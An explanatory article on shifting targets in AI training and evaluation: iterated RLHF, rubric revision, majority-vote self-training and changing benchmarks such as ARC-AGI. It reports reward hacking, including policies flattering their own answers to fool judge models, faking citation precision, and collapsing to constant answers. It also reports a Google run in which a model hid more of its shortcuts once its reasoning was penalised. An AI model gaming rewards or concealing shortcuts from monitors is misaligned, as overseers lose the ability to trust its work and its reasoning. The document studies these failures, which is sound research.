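Returns diminish even here. At d = 10, the second round adds 2.8 points, the third 1.6 and the fourth 1.2.

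The formula also implies that four rounds make the peak four times as high and four times as far away, and that enough rounds would produce any score, which can't be right. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to hold only up to some number of rounds and to break down when each round covers very little distance. They left experiments with repeated rounds to later work.

Refreshing the reward model does not reduce one kind of error, which Gao and colleagues call regressional Goodhart. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent random noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for favorable noise. When quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. This loss is part of α, which log k does not multiply. The conclusion that refreshing leaves this error unchanged depends partly on assuming that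 α stays constant, but a reward model with better data might also be less noisy. Regressional error alone would never make the gold-standard score fall, because a higher proxy score would still mean somewhat higher quality. They attribute the fall mainly to reward models scoring unfamiliar answers, a problem that refreshing does address.

### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the repeated rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some comparisons. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters was the gold standard. Each of the four rounds went as follows:

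1. The policy from the previous round wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold standard chose between them.
2. A new reward model trained on the resulting preferences, always starting from the same checkpoint.
3. The policy trained against the reward for 6,000 steps, with tests on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

The experiments compared three design choices.

| Choice | Options | Result |
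|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; a sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling scored highest |
| Reward | Latest reward model; average score of all models; lowest score of any model; one model with averaged weights | Similar results with small reward models; the average and lowest scores gained most from larger ones |
| Policy's starting point | Original policy; last policy; a point between earlier policies | The original policy was the most reliable |

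In the first round, the gold-standard score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. For an answer of 256 tokens, the longest the policy could write, this made each token about 2.2 times as likely on average. By the fourth round, all three ways of handling the data kept the score positive even at such distances. Pooling did best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and sampling did slightly better than using only the latest data.

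In the version with only the latest data, the reward model had comparisons for 1,000 instructions in the fourth round, the same number as in the first. The version therefore improved because the comparisons came from a more recent policy. Wolf and colleagues ran it with only four random seeds, compared with eight for the others, but the collapse it avoided was large.

Pooling's further advantage seems to come mostly from having more data. The sampled version also kept old comparisons, but it held the total constant and gained little from them. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, and pooling raises the total from 1,000 to 4,000. Developers with far more data might gain less from pooling.

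For most methods, improvement slowed after three rounds. Some policies also failed to recover from early overoptimisation. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold-standard score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had become less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to choose from. When the preference data was handled in the same way but each round restarted from the original policy, performance improved every round. Starting from a point between earlier policies worked better than continuing from the last one, but the worst runs still did not recover.

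The formula for k rounds assumes that the policy continues from where it stopped, which was the least successful arrangement here. The results don't refute the formula, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round instead of dividing a fixed distance into shorter stages. But the results do show that a better reward model may come too late to correct a policy that has already gone wrong. Restarting avoids this problem but discards whatever the policy had learned.

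Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design. The average proxy and gold-standard scores moved closer together, but averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full score distributions, which moved apart again in every round once the policy had changed enough.

More rounds of retraining might not remove the problem that remains. Wolf and colleagues point out that repeated RLHF is a case of performative prediction, in which the reward model is the predictive model and the policy's answers are the data that result from it. The convergence guarantee for retraining does not apply here, because a small change in a reward model can lead to a very different policy.

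### Why this moving target can help

Each round's new reward model approximated the same fixed gold standard in the region the policy had reached. Ordinary gradient descent similarly relies on local approximations of a fixed function. In the answer-length example, the retrained model's reward turns negative beyond 300 words because quality falls there, and it would do so whatever route the policy had taken.

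The benefit of retraining therefore depends on the judgments behind the labels. If people always chose the longer answer because it looked more thorough, each new reward model would reproduce the error, and retraining would push the policy toward ever longer answers. Gao and colleagues say their experiments leave out this second source of overoptimisation, the gap between labels and what people intend. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

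A policy cannot change a simulated gold standard, but it might change what real labellers prefer. The process would then be influenceable reward learning, in which the learner's actions can affect the reward it learns. If the model's own answers supply the reward, new versions of the reward have no outside standard to approximate.

### Rubrics rewritten during training

For long answers, many developers replace the single learned score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A judge model grades the answer on every criterion, and the reward is the weighted total divided by the sum of the positive weights. If the positive weights add up to 12, an answer that earns 9 points and loses 2 for a fault scores 7/12, or 0.58.

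Fixed rubrics can leave out qualities that distinguish a better answer from a worse one. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full marks as one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Policies can also learn to praise their own answers with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which the judge model often accepts as true.

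A rubric can also become less useful as the policy improves. Training of this kind commonly compares several answers to the same prompt, so a criterion that all of them satisfy adds the same amount to each score and provides no guidance. *RARE* (2026) tracked when all eight answers in a group first received full credit on each initial criterion. The number of criteria that had reached this point grew as training went on, and it grew faster later.

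Rezaei and colleagues add grading criteria as training proceeds. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and writes new criteria based on the differences. That update uses both the new criteria and the human-written ones. On several tests, policies trained this way did up to 8% better than policies trained with the human-written rubrics alone. One test used a fixed set of prompts whose rubrics contained none of the added criteria, so the gain there did not come from an easier target.

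Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the training direction is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. This supports adding criteria, but the proof assumes that every criterion already in the rubric belongs there, so the bound does not include the error that a spurious addition would introduce.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a research assistant with 8 billion parameters, trained on both permanent and changing criteria. Before training, a language model searches the web and writes the permanent criteria for each prompt. During training, it adds positive criteria for strengths that the existing criteria miss and negative ones for tricks such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise. The system drops any added criterion on which all current answers score the same, and keeps those on which scores differ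 most.

Dropping a criterion once the assistant satisfies it saves computation, but it also removes the penalty if the assistant later stops satisfying it. The permanent criteria limit that risk. Reinforcement learning raised the assistant's average score on four outside benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. People had written or checked the benchmarks' rubrics, so the improvement is real by a fixed standard. However, it reflects the whole training stage and does not isolate the effect of changing the criteria.

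*RARE* comes closer to isolating the effect of revising the rubric. The experiment continued training two copies of a partly trained policy on the same data in the same order. One copy kept the old rubric and the other got a revised one, and both rubrics then stayed fixed for 20 steps. The copy with the revised rubric finished with higher scores in all three settings. This is good evidence that one revision helps in the short term, but 20 steps would not reveal errors that build up over many revisions.

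Rewriting the rubric during training makes the reward curve harder to interpret, because the curve mixes changes in the policy with changes in the rubric. *HarnessRL* (2026) describes a chemistry task on which the reward diverged from a separate measure of quality. One update introduced criteria about coupling chemistry, a later one restored two of them, and another then reduced their weights. At one point the reward fell because the rubric had changed. To separate the two effects, *HarnessRL* scores the same recorded answers with the old rubric and the proposed one before adopting the new one. Samuel's checkers program similarly recomputed old scores with the new weights.

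The content of a rubric can also drift. In *EvoLM* (2026), the rubrics and the policy develop together. With one of the prompts used in the experiments, the share of criteria that checked correctness fell from 26.0% at step 100 to 9.7% at step 1,000. The average rubric grew from 4.9 to 11.4 criteria over the same period, so the number of correctness criteria fell only from about 1.3 to 1.1, but the added criteria probably diluted their influence. *EvoLM* presents the changes as improvement, and the percentages are also consistent with that, since a good policy makes fewer factual mistakes for a rubric to catch. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns of "criterion drift" and feedback loops in such systems.

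*MetaRubric* (2026) tries to limit the drift by preserving the initial rubric's intended requirements while revising individual criteria in response to the policy's errors. It also uses three stronger judge models and a separate set of prompts to check whether a rising reward reflects better answers.

Another objection, raised in *RubricArmor* (2026), is that rubrics revised during training respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced, so a trick can earn reward before anyone writes a criterion against it. The paper proposes simulating such tricks and repairing the rubric before training starts.

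*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead randomly omits some criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on a simple template. The target moves constantly, but its movement doesn't depend on the policy, so dropout avoids self-dependent drift. The full list never changes, so dropout can't supply a criterion that the list lacks.

Rubrics can also be combined with a check that does not depend on a judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system for writing graphics-processor code that combines rubric scores with the results of running the code, so code that only looks good to the judge gets no reward. This works well where such a test exists, but essays and advice seldom have one.

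### Google's misapplied penalty

Developers can also change a reward by accident. In one Google training run, a penalty for shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways to earn reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that returns the answers a test expects without computing them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end.

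The intended objective of solving tasks without shortcuts was partly replaced by solving them without writing about shortcuts. Suppose passing a test earns 1 point, failing it honestly earns 0, and the penalty for a shortcut is 2 points. If the penalty depends on the solution, passing with a shortcut always scores −1, which is worse than failing honestly. If it depends on the model's written reasoning, passing with a shortcut scores −1 only when the reasoning mentions the shortcut, and 1 otherwise.

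The replacement was incomplete, since the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Even so, someone tracking only the vocabulary of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the solutions got worse. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often, although the comparison covers only two runs.

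## Models rewarded by their own majority vote, 2025 to 2026

Reward models and rubrics rely on judgments from people or other models. In 2025, several research groups tried to avoid needing such judgments by training language models on questions with no answer key and rewarding each answer that matched the model's most frequent answer to the same question.

When a language model answers the same maths problem many times, its most frequent answer tends to be more accurate than a single sample. This majority-vote reward relies on that tendency, so training on the vote can teach the model to give on its first try the answer it would otherwise have reached only by voting.

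### How a vote becomes a reward

Two groups developed nearly the same method at about the same time: Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Each round has four steps:

1. The model answers a question many times. Shafayat and colleagues used 32 samples, and Zuo and colleagues used 64.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each sample and counts how often each one occurs.
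3. The most frequent answer becomes the label. Samples that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded samples more likely. The next round takes a new vote with the updated model.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to some question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. The vote picks the wrong answer, so training makes it more common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how much more common. If a share p of the samples gives the majority answer and the model adapts fully to the reward from one vote, the new share is

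kp/(kp + 1 − p)

where k = e^(1/β) and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. A real update covers only part of this distance. The table takes k = 2, which doubles the odds of the majority answer each time. The last column applies the same formula but rewards the true answer.

| Updates | Measured reward (share giving the wrong answer) | Accuracy | Accuracy if the true answer earned the reward |
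|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 57% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 73% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 96% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Both ways of training end with a measured reward of 99.9%, so the reward curve would look like a success in either case.

Majority voting moves the target to the learner by using the model's most common answer as the label. Training then removes the remaining disagreement among the model's samples. Any answer the model gives every time is a fixed point, whether or not it is correct. Training cannot move the model away from it, because a reward that every sample earns gives no guidance, as with a rubric criterion that every answer meets.

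Luck can affect the outcome of early votes. With 16 samples from the model in the example, the right answer would win the first vote outright about 14% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that labels with low agreement may change if the model answers again. But after one update in the wrong direction, the right answer makes up only 25% of samples and has less than a 1% chance of winning the next vote.

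### Gains without an answer key

Despite this risk, the early results were impressive. Zuo and colleagues trained models on the questions of a benchmark without their answers, then tested them on the same questions. One of the models was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that specialises in maths. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of its majority answer over 64 samples rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Its accuracy on single samples also rose on most benchmarks:

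| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| AMC (maths contest) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| AIME 2024 (harder maths contest) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On MATH-500, a single answer after training was more accurate than the majority vote of 64 answers before training. If training had only taught the model to give its original majority answers, single-answer accuracy could not have exceeded 66.4%, the accuracy of that vote.

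Zuo and colleagues attribute part of the success to "lucky hits", where a sample gets the correct reward even though the vote is wrong. Suppose the true answer is 7 and ten samples give 3, 3, 7, 12, 15, 20, 21, 30, 44 and 50. The vote picks 3, so two wrong samples get a reward and the right one doesn't. The other seven samples are also wrong and correctly get nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the true answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

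That 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model initially got about 13% of its answers right, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time. Lucky hits also require the wrong answers to differ from one another. In the example with a 40–60 split, all the wrong samples agree, so every reward is wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on each of three training sets and measured its accuracy on three maths contests it had not trained on. With two of the sets, majority-vote training did about as well as training on the true answers. Peak accuracy was around double the starting level with all three sets.

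### Collapse to a single answer

The third training set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 harder maths problems. Test accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, at about three quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, while accuracy from training on true answers kept improving. The measured reward jumped around when accuracy fell. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every question with 1 and some incoherent text. Longer training on one of the easier sets also led to a collapse.

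The formula for a single question implies instead that the model would settle on its initial majority answer to each question, which for most questions was not 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward depends only on agreement, so giving the same answer to every question earns the maximum. A model trained on a stream of new questions can learn to do this once and earn the full reward on all of them, which may be easier than learning to solve hard problems.

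Small training sets seem safer for the same reason. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer to each question. It then had little left to learn from, and its accuracy stayed high.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on physics, chemistry and biology questions. Majority voting helped at first, but performance collapsed after about 500 updates. By update 846, the model was answering 0 to every question and receiving the full reward of 1.

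One of these questions asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model worked out the correct mass, 68.4 grams, in its written reasoning, but gave 0 as its final answer. In another, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. The model could still solve these problems, but the reward had trained it to answer 0 anyway. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes the same behaviour in maths, with sound reasoning followed by a final answer of 0.

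In the comparison by Rahman and colleagues, only models with extra maths training improved under majority voting without failing later. Llama-3.2-3B, from another model family, failed at first but improved under the same reward after further training on about 52 billion tokens of maths text and on worked solutions that included the reasoning. This suggests the outcome depends heavily on what a model can do before the voting starts.

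Better settings may only postpone the collapse. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data.

### Can voting teach a model anything new?

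He et al. argue that majority-vote rewards only sharpen a model's existing preferences. Their proof treats one question at a time and assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each update makes it more common. Under these assumptions, the model converges to giving its initial majority answer every time, so training helps if that answer is right and otherwise entrenches the mistake.

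They also trained a small model separately on each of 25 maths problems. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct on only three problems, and on the other 22 it made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. This experiment rewarded confidence measured from the model's own probabilities instead of votes, so it supports the general argument but does not test majority voting directly.

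Another of their results fits the argument less well. Each of six further training runs used a single problem on which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers. Even so, the model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. An analysis that treats each question in isolation cannot explain how training on one problem improved answers to others.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A model uses the same weights for every question, and each update combines the effects of a whole batch of questions. They estimate that with batches of 64 or more, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself, but many wrong labels can do harm if their errors push the weights in the same direction.

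The argument depends on whether the errors on different questions cancel. Suppose each question in a batch contributes 1 unit in a useful direction that all the questions share, plus an error of 3 units. With 256 questions, the useful parts add up to 256. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of questions, to about 3 × 16 = 48. If they all point the same way, they add up to 768 and overwhelm the useful part. A larger batch therefore solves the problem if the errors are unrelated, but not if they all point the same way.

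To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated the update that majority voting would produce and the one that true answers would produce, using the same samples from the same model. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Even two updates based on true answers differ if they come from different questions. So the researchers split the questions into halves and measured three cosines between them: X between a voting update and a true-answer update, Y between two true-answer updates, and Z between two voting updates. The ratio

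X/√(YZ)

estimates how closely the two kinds of update would agree if the batch were large enough to remove the noise from the choice of questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the three cosines were 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, which gives a ratio of almost exactly 1. Across five models from two families, the estimates lay between 0.997 and 1.013. Values slightly above 1 are sampling error.

In the most telling experiment, the researchers corrupted true labels in two ways. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped about the same share by a single rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

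| Share of rewards flipped | Agreement after random flips | Agreement after rule-based flips |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

A short calculation explains the middle column. If each reward has a 30% chance of flipping, a correct answer receives 0.7 on average and a wrong one receives 0.3. The advantage of being correct shrinks from 1 to 0.4 but stays positive. Under the common rule, short answers receive too much reward on every question, and at 30% the update points slightly away from the true update.

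Majority voting behaved much like random flips, in that its errors on different questions were about as unrelated as those of an uninformative reward. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B, the researchers' main model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The researchers estimated that the combined update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

### Where the two accounts meet

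Two training runs can end in different places even when their single updates agree, and Wilson and colleagues found that theirs did. They trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same sequence of questions, once with majority votes and once with true answers. After 20 updates, they tested both versions on MATH-500, where few problems resembled the training questions.

| | Before training | After training on votes | After training on true answers |
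|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority of 64 samples | 74.7% | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| Gain in single-sample accuracy, in percentage points | – | 23.7 | 26.2 |

Training with majority-vote rewards made the model give its majority answer more reliably but improved that answer much less, largely as He and colleagues would predict. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems, and training still corrected 13 of these, about three times the rate at which wrong majorities became right when the researchers merely drew new samples. The gain in majority accuracy was far smaller than the one Zuo and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but that model had trained on the test questions themselves. Qwen models also improve under some rewards unrelated to correctness, as Wilson and colleagues note, so part of any gain may not come from the votes.

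The collapses also fit the shared-update account. Answering 0 to everything is an error in the same direction on every question, so a larger batch would reinforce it. The weights that let a correct lesson spread between questions can also spread this error. It is still unclear how a model gets from scattered errors to a shared one, and the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, with runs of 26 updates, were too short to show it. Over the nine updates they examined most closely, the voting errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

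Batch size may also have contributed to the collapse of Shafayat and colleagues' models, which were trained on 16 questions per update. Wilson and colleagues estimate that, for three of their own models, the shared signal overtakes question-specific effects at between 37 and 66 questions per update. This is only a possible reason for the collapse, because the two groups used different models and errors can also cancel across successive updates.

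### Anchoring the labels

Researchers have proposed many ways to keep the labels from following the model. The proposals differ in what they hold fixed, and most leave something important under the model's control. *MS-TTRL* (2026) observes that most methods in this area still use an answer's frequency to choose the label or to decide how far to trust it.

The simplest way to keep the target from moving is to take the labels from a frozen model. Shafayat and colleagues recorded the model's majority vote on every question before training and used those votes as labels throughout. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to training with fresh votes. A model that answered 1 to everything would earn a reward only on questions where the original vote was also 1. But the original mistakes are never corrected, so the question with a 40–60 split keeps its wrong label.

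Frozen labels also become less useful as the model changes. After 20 updates, Wilson and colleagues relabelled their model's samples with the original model's votes. These labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones (33% correct compared with 35%), but the resulting update contained only 63% of the useful part of the true-answer update, compared with 98% for fresh votes.

One version of *Co-rewarding* uses a slowly updated teacher as a compromise. The teacher's weights are a running average of the model's past weights, much like a target network with soft copying. This reduces the effect of a temporary fault in the model on the labels, but the teacher still gets all its information from the model. If the average moves 1% of the way toward the model's current weights at each update and the model settles on answering 0, the model's new weights make up 95% of the teacher after 300 updates.

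Another version of *Co-rewarding* rephrases each question and uses the majority answer to one wording to label answers to the other. In its experiments, this reduced collapse and usually beat ordinary voting, even when ordinary voting was trained on both wordings. The method can catch mistakes that depend on the wording, but not a misconception that leads to the same wrong answer in both wordings. It would also miss a model that already answers 0 to every question, because that model's answers to the two wordings would always match.

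A memory of earlier votes works much like a slow teacher. Suppose the system keeps a running count for each question, and the right answer gets 10 of the 16 samples in each of the first three votes. If the model then collapses and gives the answer 0 in all 16 samples, the right answer still leads by 30 to 16. After another such vote it trails by 30 to 32. The memory therefore delays the wrong answer's lead, provided that the right answer led at first and the same questions come back. It can also withhold the reward from a collapsed model without repairing it, because reinforcement learning can't make a correct answer more likely if no sample contains one.

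Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give a higher reward when the intermediate reasoning steps already point towards the model's final answer. In principle this should penalise a solution that works out 68.4 grams and then answers 0. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B reached 51.2% with this reward, compared with 51.8% for a standard method that used true answers. But the method uses the model's own probabilities to determine which answer a step points towards. A model that had thoroughly learned to answer 0 might assign 0 a high probability after every step, and its reasoning would then count as consistent.

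Checking with tools makes the reward depend on something outside the model. A model may struggle to integrate a function, but a program can test the proposed result by calculating a few values. Code can run against tests, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. He and colleagues argue that such checks are more promising for long training because they don't become less reliable as the model changes. However, the model still writes the tool's input. If it misreads a word problem and writes a program for the wrong calculation, the program will confirm the wrong answer. If it writes the tests as well as the code, both can contain the same mistake.

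A small set of problems with known answers can help decide when to stop training, even if the reward comes only from majority votes. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, for this purpose. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same point in training as accuracy on the other tests, so stopping there preserved most of the gain.

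## Benchmarks revised as AI systems improve, 2018 to 2026

In the majority-vote experiments, a small set of problems with known answers showed when training had begun to do harm. Benchmarks serve a similar purpose in public. Developers, customers and journalists use these standard tests to compare AI systems. Their maintainers keep changing them, often because the systems have improved.

### What a score depends on

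A benchmark score depends on the tasks, the answer key, the scoring rule and the harness, which is the software around a model during a test. The harness controls the model's memory, tools and number of attempts. Many benchmarks also compare the score with a human baseline. Changing any of these five parts changes the target. A criterion version is a complete, dated specification of all five.

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 programming tasks, and skilled programmers solve 80. The benchmark's maintainers find that 20 of the tasks the model failed have broken answer keys. They remove those tasks, and the model's score rises to 75%. A new harness then allows a second attempt, and the model solves half of the 20 tasks it still fails. It now scores 87.5% and appears to have overtaken the programmers, although neither has changed and nobody has retested the programmers under the new conditions.

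Maintainers also replace whole tests. Wang, Singh and colleagues released GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, in 2018. By mid-2019 the best system scored 88.4, compared with 87.1 for people, so the test had little room left to show progress, a condition called saturation. Its successor, SuperGLUE, had eight harder tasks, on which the best initial system trailed people by about 18 points. The gap had reopened only because the test was different, and systems passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021. By October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* described new benchmarks as created and solved "with clockwork regularity".

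### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20%, and the best competition entry of 2024 reached 53.5%. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then made rapid progress.

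ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, and people took about 300 seconds per task, up from 30 on the previous version. At launch, ARC Prize (2025), the nonprofit that maintains the series, reported 0% for language models without extended reasoning and single-digit scores for reasoning systems.

The foundation explains the next replacement in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It had kept the official tasks private so that models could not memorise them, but these tasks closely resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour codes in its reasoning,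 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. This is good evidence that the model had learned the format, but it doesn't establish how much that contributed to its score.

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

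| Version | First results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 92.5% (Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 0% to single digits | 91.25% (competition winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.26% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The launch figure for the third version comes from ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the December result from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Competition entries run offline with tight compute limits, so their results are not directly comparable with those of commercial models.

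In June 2026 the foundation published scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on all three versions. The model scored up to 92.5% on the first, 72.1% on the second and 1.5% on the third. Anyone who followed only the newest test would have seen AI scores fall from near-human to almost zero between 2025 and 2026.

That drop is part of the design. *ARC-AGI-3* says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human intelligence, and calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". If each new version is built from whatever current systems cannot do, the series behaves like the scalar model with a sensitivity of 1, in which the learner advances and the gap stays the same. Progress can still be measured on the individual versions, since new models can take the old tests.

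### The first changes to ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 also changed between versions. It scores each level as (h/a)², up to a cap, where a is the number of actions the AI needs and h is a human baseline. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last is worth a third of the total.

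At first, h was the second-best human result and the cap was 100%. On 14 April 2026 the foundation changed h to the median result among people who completed the level and raised the cap to 115%. Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 16 and 20 actions. An AI that needs 20 would have scored (10/20)², or 25%, under the old rule, and scores (14/20)², or 49%, under the new one.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest actions, so a baseline close to the best human run partly rewarded luck. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on all but one level could not get 100% overall. Both corrections are sensible. The foundation put the net effect at half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is trivial for people's scores, but the best model in the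 April version of *ARC-AGI-3* scored only 0.50% overall. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) also lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public games on the same day.

The next change came on 1 June, in the posts that announced Opus 4.8's score. The original prompt told models that their whole reply would be carried into the next turn, but GPT and Gemini models still tended to reply with only an action, leaving no notes for later turns. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a prompt that explicitly invited notes. It added that the foundation would not retest the six models it had already scored, because this would cost about $40,000.

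Opus 4.8's record of 1.5% and the earlier scores therefore came from different versions of the criterion. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. The old prompt may have lowered GPT-5.5's score. It probably affected Opus 4.7 less, since ARC Prize had seen the problem only in GPT and Gemini models.

### One model, two harnesses

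In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation promised that official scores would not use a harness, meaning tools or strategies added to a minimal common interface. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a specially built harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness contained a strategy that suited some games, so a high score partly measured the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness.

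OpenAI objected to the minimal interface. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) attributed much of the difficulty to two features of the official software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

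OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The foundation's objection to specially built harnesses does not apply to these settings, because they include no information about the games and OpenAI uses them in its own products.

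In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted the distinction between harnesses made for the benchmark, which he ruled out, and general settings available to every customer, which he allowed. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if providers used different settings, but considered this acceptable as long as testers clearly reported the settings and costs.

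On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and the foundation published results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the semi-private games, which testers show to models but do not publish, at six levels of reasoning effort:

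| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

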